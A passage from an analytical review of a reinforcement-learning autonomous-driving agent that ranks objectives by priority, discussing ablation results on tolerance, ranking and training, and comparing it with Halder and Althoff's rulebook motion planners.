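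The agent is still far from safe, since it collided in more than a third of its drives at full density. The results also come from only three seeds. If each seed counts as one independent trial, the agent's lead over IQN in success is only about 1.5 to 2 standard errors at each density. The pattern is consistent enough to be encouraging, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

### What the other runs isolate

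Abouelazm and colleagues also varied the tolerance, the ranking and whether the agent used priorities in training. The partial ranking places risk and lane keeping below safety and above progress, but doesn't rank them against each other. "No" under training means that the agent used the priorities only to choose actions, and its training targets covered every action. The three figures in each cell are for densities 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

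| Tolerance | Ranking | Priorities in training | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Complete | No | 0.722, 0.567, 0.463 | 0.245, 0.416, 0.507 |
| 0.4 | Complete | Yes | 0.763, 0.580, 0.455 | 0.217, 0.403, 0.512 |
| 0.2 | Complete | No | 0.816, 0.646, 0.612 | 0.136, 0.277, 0.335 |
| 0.2 | Complete | Yes | 0.816, 0.679, 0.637 | 0.175, 0.314, 0.353 |
| 0.2 | Partial | No | 0.692, 0.514, 0.503 | 0.250, 0.440, 0.453 |
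| 0.2 | Partial | Yes | 0.797, 0.630, 0.642 | 0.161, 0.337, 0.343 |

The tolerance made the largest difference under the complete ranking. With priorities in training, halving it raised the agent's success at full density from 0.455, below the ensemble's 0.498, to 0.637. The researchers tried only two tolerances, so an even smaller one might work better. They also chose the better one using the same intersections on which they report its results, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

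Using priorities in training had more mixed effects. At a tolerance of 0.2 under the complete ranking, it raised success at the two higher densities but increased collisions at every density. The agent trained with priorities left the road less often. Together, these two kinds of safety failure occurred in 18.5%, 31.9% and 36.0% of drives with priorities in training, compared with 15.8%, 30.9% and 34.8% without.

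The gain in success must therefore have come from elsewhere. For both baselines, the rates of success, collision and leaving the road add up to almost 100%. For the agent trained without priorities, 2.6%, 4.5% and 4.0% of drives fall into none of these categories, presumably because the car stopped or ran out of time. With priorities in training, almost none do. So the training seems to have helped the car finish its drives rather than avoid safety failures. The differences in safety are small compared with the spread between runs, but they don't suggest that priorities in training made this agent safer. On these averages, the agent trained without priorities ranks higher under the paper's own ordering, which puts safety first.

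Priorities in training had a much larger effect under the partial ranking, where they raised success by 10 to 14 percentage points and reduced collisions at every density. With these priorities, the partial ranking did about as well as the complete one. Two actions could be incomparable only in the partial-ranking runs, since a complete ranking leaves no conflicts. The paper doesn't report how often risk and lane keeping favoured different actions, so it is hard to tell how much the handling of incomparability contributed.

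In other runs, the researchers replaced quantile dominance with a risk-sensitive statistic, either conditional value at risk or a combination of the mean and the variance. At a tolerance of 0.4 and full density, the success rate was 0.224 with conditional value at risk, 0.365 with the mean and variance, and 0.455 with quantile dominance. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the loss of distributional structure. But if quantile dominance is a difference of averages, the runs show only that averages worked better than two other summaries. The training rule may also have disadvantaged those two summaries, because it picks the next action by its average return.

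No run uses plain expected returns within the same hierarchy. Such a run, with the same normalisation, would test the simplification directly. It should choose the same actions as quantile dominance, except for differences caused by rounding and the final random choice. If it did, the gains over the baselines would have to come from the priorities, the tolerance or the separate heads.

Another baseline learned one head per objective but chose actions by the plain average of the heads. It did poorly, with success rates of 0.594, 0.374 and 0.391. This average weights comfort and safety equally, so the result is weak evidence about how well-chosen weights would perform. IQN and the ensemble did use weights that reflected each objective's level in the hierarchy, but the paper tests only one set of them. A stronger comparison would keep the separate heads, try several sets of weights, and tune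 each method equally.

### The planner behind the agent

Abouelazm and colleagues took three things from Halder and Althoff's 2025 planner: the relations between actions, the order in which objectives are processed, and the final random choice. Halder and Althoff's group had the idea of planning with partial rankings by 2023, when the Technical University of Munich advertised student projects under the title *Motion Planning with partially ordered Rulebooks*, with Althoff as supervisor and Halder as advisor.

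The planner samples possible paths for the current situation and compares them, whereas the agent learns from experience which actions tend to work. Sampling works with almost any measure of a rule violation. However, Halder and colleagues point out that it is only *probabilistically complete*, which means that the chance of finding a solution approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, but a limited number of samples may not find one. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, rulebook planners must also evaluate every option on every objective. Their agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of objectives.

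Halder's next planner, from April 2026, uses a complete ranking and fixed bands instead of pairwise tolerances. Halder and colleagues measured how far the bands moved the result from the strict lexicographic optimum. In 10,000 simulated problems with eight ranked objectives, the average extra violation fell as they added bands. In one example with a few wide bands, the chosen solution broke the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third. The driving agent's tolerance allows the same kind of trade-off.

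The two systems also have different roles in a car. Halder and colleagues intend their planner as a fallback for when an ordinary planner can't find a path that satisfies every rule. A human operator or a verification program should approve the path before the car follows it, and if neither does, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The learning agent has no such check on its choices, although Abouelazm and colleagues plan to let external systems evaluate some objectives, such as obeying traffic lights, and to include the results in the priority order.
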